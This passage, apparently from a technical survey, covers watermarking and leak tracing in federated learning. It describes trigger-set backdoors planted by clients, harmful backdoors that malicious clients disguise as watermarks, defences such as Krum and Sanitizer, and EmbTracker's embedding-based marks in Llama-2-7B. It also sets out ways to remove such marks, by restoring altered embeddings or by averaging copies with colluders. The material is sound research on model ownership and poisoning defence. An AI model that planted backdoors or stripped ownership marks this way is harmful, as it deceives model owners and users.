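The theorem guarantees at least M correct bits plus half of the rest, where M is the number of values available to store them. Ten clients with 100 bits each and 600 available values can therefore store at least 800 of their 1,000 bits correctly. The theorem doesn't cover trigger sets, which can conflict in a different way.

In *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*, Luo and Chow (2024) gave pairs of clients the same trigger pattern with different target labels. For example, two clients might both use a white square in the corner, one to mean class 1 and the other class 2. The model can give a picture only one label, so the two clients' recall on the same pictures cannot total more than 100%. Average recall among the honest clients fell from 98.9% to 62.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 100% to 49.3% on clothing pictures. Clients that use lists of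 unrelated pictures are much less likely to choose the same triggers by accident.

Another kind of collision occurs when one suspect model passes several clients' tests. *Who Leaked the Model?* (2023) points out that no one can then tell whose copy it was. *FLClear* (2025) tries to avoid conflicts by training a second, transposed network that shares weights with the main one and can reconstruct each client's mark as a picture.

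Client marks can also expose free riders, who join the project to get the model but do no training. In the FedIPR experiments, honest clients' bit strings were almost fully readable within 30 rounds. Two simulated free riders matched about half of their bits, which is the rate expected by chance.

### When a watermark looks like poisoning

A malicious client can plant a harmful backdoor the same way an honest client plants a watermark, and the server can't tell from the weights which is which. In Luo and Chow's experiments, half of the 20 clients planted harmful backdoors. With ordinary averaging, these backdoors worked at least 95% of the time without conflicts between the watermarks.

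Servers can defend themselves by replacing the plain average with a method that limits unusual updates. Krum selects a client model that lies close to the others, and Multi-Krum averages several such models. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. Bulyan combines Krum with a trimmed mean. Li and colleagues measured how such defences and other common federated practices affected trigger sets planted by ten clients, each with 80 triggers. The last two rows give the worst cases they report.

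| Federated training on CIFAR-10 | Trigger recall |
|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 98.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.8% |
| Bulyan | 68.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 63.3% |
| Noise added to clients' models | 97.5% |
| Only some clients selected each round | 68.8% |

If the labels were random, even the 63.3% would be overwhelming evidence, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻³⁰. But these triggers are adversarial examples, which may also fool independent models. The researchers found that triggers made on a separate network, from unrelated photographs, produced the intended label only about 10% of the time. That makes accidental matches less of a concern, but Liu and colleagues' false claims show that a determined accuser can make adversarial examples that carry over to other models much better.

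The filters probably removed so little because many clients were planting marks at once, so a marked update was not unusual. But a filter that lets most planted answers through may also let through those of a malicious client. A stricter filter would protect users better but erase more of the honest clients' evidence. WAFFLE avoids this conflict because the server adds its mark by retraining the model after filtering.

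Luo and Chow's scheme, Sanitizer, tries to preserve the clients' marks while making them harmless. In each round, the server does the following with every client's model:

1. Train a copy to forget ordinary photographs, and find the 20% of its units whose weights change most. These are likely to carry the backdoor.
2. Extract those units as a small network and search it for the client's trigger, continuing from the previous round's result.
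3. Set the same units to zero in the client's model before averaging.

After the last round, the server retrains the model to ignore each recovered trigger on ordinary photographs. It also trains the model to give the planted answer when the trigger appears on its client's artificial background, such as a plain coloured picture. Each client is assigned a different background, so two clients can use the same trigger, such as a white square.

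On CIFAR-10, Sanitizer cut the success rate of harmful backdoors from 97.0% to 12.2%, close to chance. Average recall of the honest marks was 99.95%, or 99.75% when their triggers conflicted. Accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 92.1% for a model with no backdoors or cleaning. Most of that loss came from the backdoors, since the backdoored model's accuracy was 88.1% without Sanitizer. The loss was much larger than FedIPR's, probably because every client altered 10% of its data.

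Sanitizer also requires clients to trust the server, which reconstructs their secret triggers and plants the final marks itself. A dishonest server could impersonate a client or leave out its mark. The coloured backgrounds are out-of-distribution triggers, so a thief's service could filter them out.

### Encrypted averages and added noise

The server can clean or filter the clients' models only if it can see them. Clients may refuse to share them, because an update can reveal something about their private data. Secure aggregation gives the server the average but not the individual models. WAFFLE still works in this case because it retrains only the average, but Sanitizer doesn't because it has to inspect each client's model.

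*Homomorphic encryption* goes further by letting the server average the weights while they stay encrypted. The server never sees a usable model, so it can't retrain one on triggers. In 2021 Xiyao Liu, Shuo Shao and colleagues proposed a scheme for this setting in which a client plants the mark. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which one client, the initiator, plants the trigger set and enlarges its gradients to offset the averaging. A defensive server would look for enlarged updates, but here encryption hides them, whether they come from the initiator or an attacker.

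Clients can also add random noise to their models before sending them. In the FedIPR tests, the lowest reported recall with noise was 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Szyller and Asokan's private training did far more damage, but it also capped each training example's influence. The FedIPR result shows that triggers can survive noisy updates, but not that they would survive strict privacy protection.

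Selecting only some clients each round lowered recall more, to as little as 62.5% on CIFAR-100. A client's planted answers presumably fade during rounds when it doesn't take part, so a client that wants lasting evidence has reason to take part near the end of training.

### Finding the client who leaked the model

To trace a leak to one client, the server has to mark each client's copy differently.

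*FedTracker* (2022) uses a shared trigger set to prove ownership and a separate fingerprint in each client's weights to identify the source of a leak, so tracing requires access to the leaked weights. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) presents TraMark, which can trace a leaked model using only queries. TraMark reserves a small region of the weights for the mark and trains that region separately for each client. In classification, each client needs its own target label, so a ten-class model can serve at most ten clients. The paper gives an expected false-positive rate of one divided by the number of classes, or 10% for a ten-class model. *FedOT* (2026) extends tracing to image generators. It ties the mark to the component that turns the generator's internal representation into an image, so replacing that component removes the mark but badly damages the images.

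*EmbTracker* traces copies of language models without training a separate mark for each client. A language model stores an embedding for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Federated projects often leave this table unchanged and train only small add-on modules, which are cheaper to send. EmbTracker puts the mark in the table as follows:

1. Each client signs a message with its private key. A hash of the signature selects a word from the vocabulary as that client's trigger.
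2. The server chooses a general trigger word and trains only that word's embedding, until sentences containing the word produce a planted answer.
3. In each client's copy, the server writes the trained embedding over that of the client's own trigger word. It restores the general trigger word to its original embedding.
4. The clients train their add-on modules. The server averages these and trains them briefly to strengthen the planted answer, again using the general trigger.

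In Llama-2-7B, the trained embedding has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model's parameters. To trace a leak, the server tries every client's trigger word on the suspect model. It identifies a client as the source if only that client's word produces the planted answer at least 90% of the time.

The main experiments used ten clients, 20 rounds and 11 datasets. The table gives some results for clients whose data had similar distributions.

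| Task | Accuracy, unmarked → marked | Recall for the client's own trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of a sentence | 96.4% → 96.1% | 100% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries by topic | 98.8% → 98.4% | 100% |
| General-knowledge questions (NQ) | 74.8% → 74.7% | 98.6% |
| Questions about text in pictures | 75.9% → 74.3% | 99.2% |
| Questions about pictures that need outside knowledge | 49.7% → 46.3% | 96.1% |

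Recall was at least 95% on every dataset, including when the data was unevenly distributed. Most accuracy changes were within two points. With uneven data, accuracy on the sentiment task rose by 3.3 points, which suggests differences of this size may partly reflect variation between training runs.

On two question-answering datasets, other clients' trigger words produced the planted answer, a distinctive phrase inviting the reader to click on a malicious link, less than 10% of the time. A real owner should use a harmless phrase. In a two-class task, an unmarked model will often give the planted label, so the owner needs a control like IBM's, using sentences that get the other label without the trigger word.

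Choosing words by hash can give two clients the same word. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the chance of this is about 0.14% for ten clients, but a duplicate is almost certain with 1,000, so the server should reject duplicates. It should also reject common words, because overwriting a word's embedding destroys its normal meaning in that client's copy.

The mark held up well against the attacks in the paper. Recall stayed above or close to 90% in almost all fine-tuning tests and above 95% after quantisation. In another test, a client planted its own mark by the same method. The original trigger then had 98.4% recall and the new one 99.7%, so a judge would need dated registrations to tell which came first.

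A client who knows the method has a simpler attack if the base model is public, as it often is. Neither the clients nor the server's later training changes the embedding table, so the client could compare its table with the published one, find the altered word and restore its original embedding. The paper assumes that clients don't know about the watermark and doesn't test this attack. The scheme would be safer if the server had never released the model's original weights.

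### Clients who pool their copies

EmbTracker also assumes that clients don't cooperate. Two clients who compared their embedding tables would find that two words differ and that the same marked embedding appears under a different word in each copy. Each could then replace the marked embedding with the clean one from the other's copy. TraMark's designers acknowledge a similar weakness. The main-task weights are identical in all copies, so any differences reveal the region that holds the mark. They suggest giving each client a personalised model, which would hide the mark among other differences.

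*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) notes that one person could pose as several clients to collect several marked copies of the model. Extra copies wouldn't help against WAFFLE, because every client gets the same mark and removing it takes more data.

Clients can also weaken marks in the weights by averaging their copies. Suppose the server adds a different secret pattern of strength s to the weights of each client's copy, and all the patterns are at right angles to each other. If c clients average their copies, each of their patterns remains at strength s/c. With two colluders, each pattern keeps half its strength, and the server may be able to identify both clients. With many colluders, the patterns can become too faint to detect.

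Trigger sets are less predictable, because halving a change to the weights doesn't halve the number of planted answers. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that planting a different mark in each copy was not enough to trace colluders. Its method averages random groups of copies during training and adjusts the marks so they survive the averaging. Tracing also remained mostly reliable when colluders instead built a model by taking each layer from one of their copies at random.

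A client could also leak a copy from an earlier round. *BlackCATT* acknowledges that its marks take time to develop, so a thief might accept a slightly less accurate model in exchange for a weaker mark. EmbTracker's marks were close to full strength after one or two rounds, and WAFFLE plants its mark before the first client receives the model.
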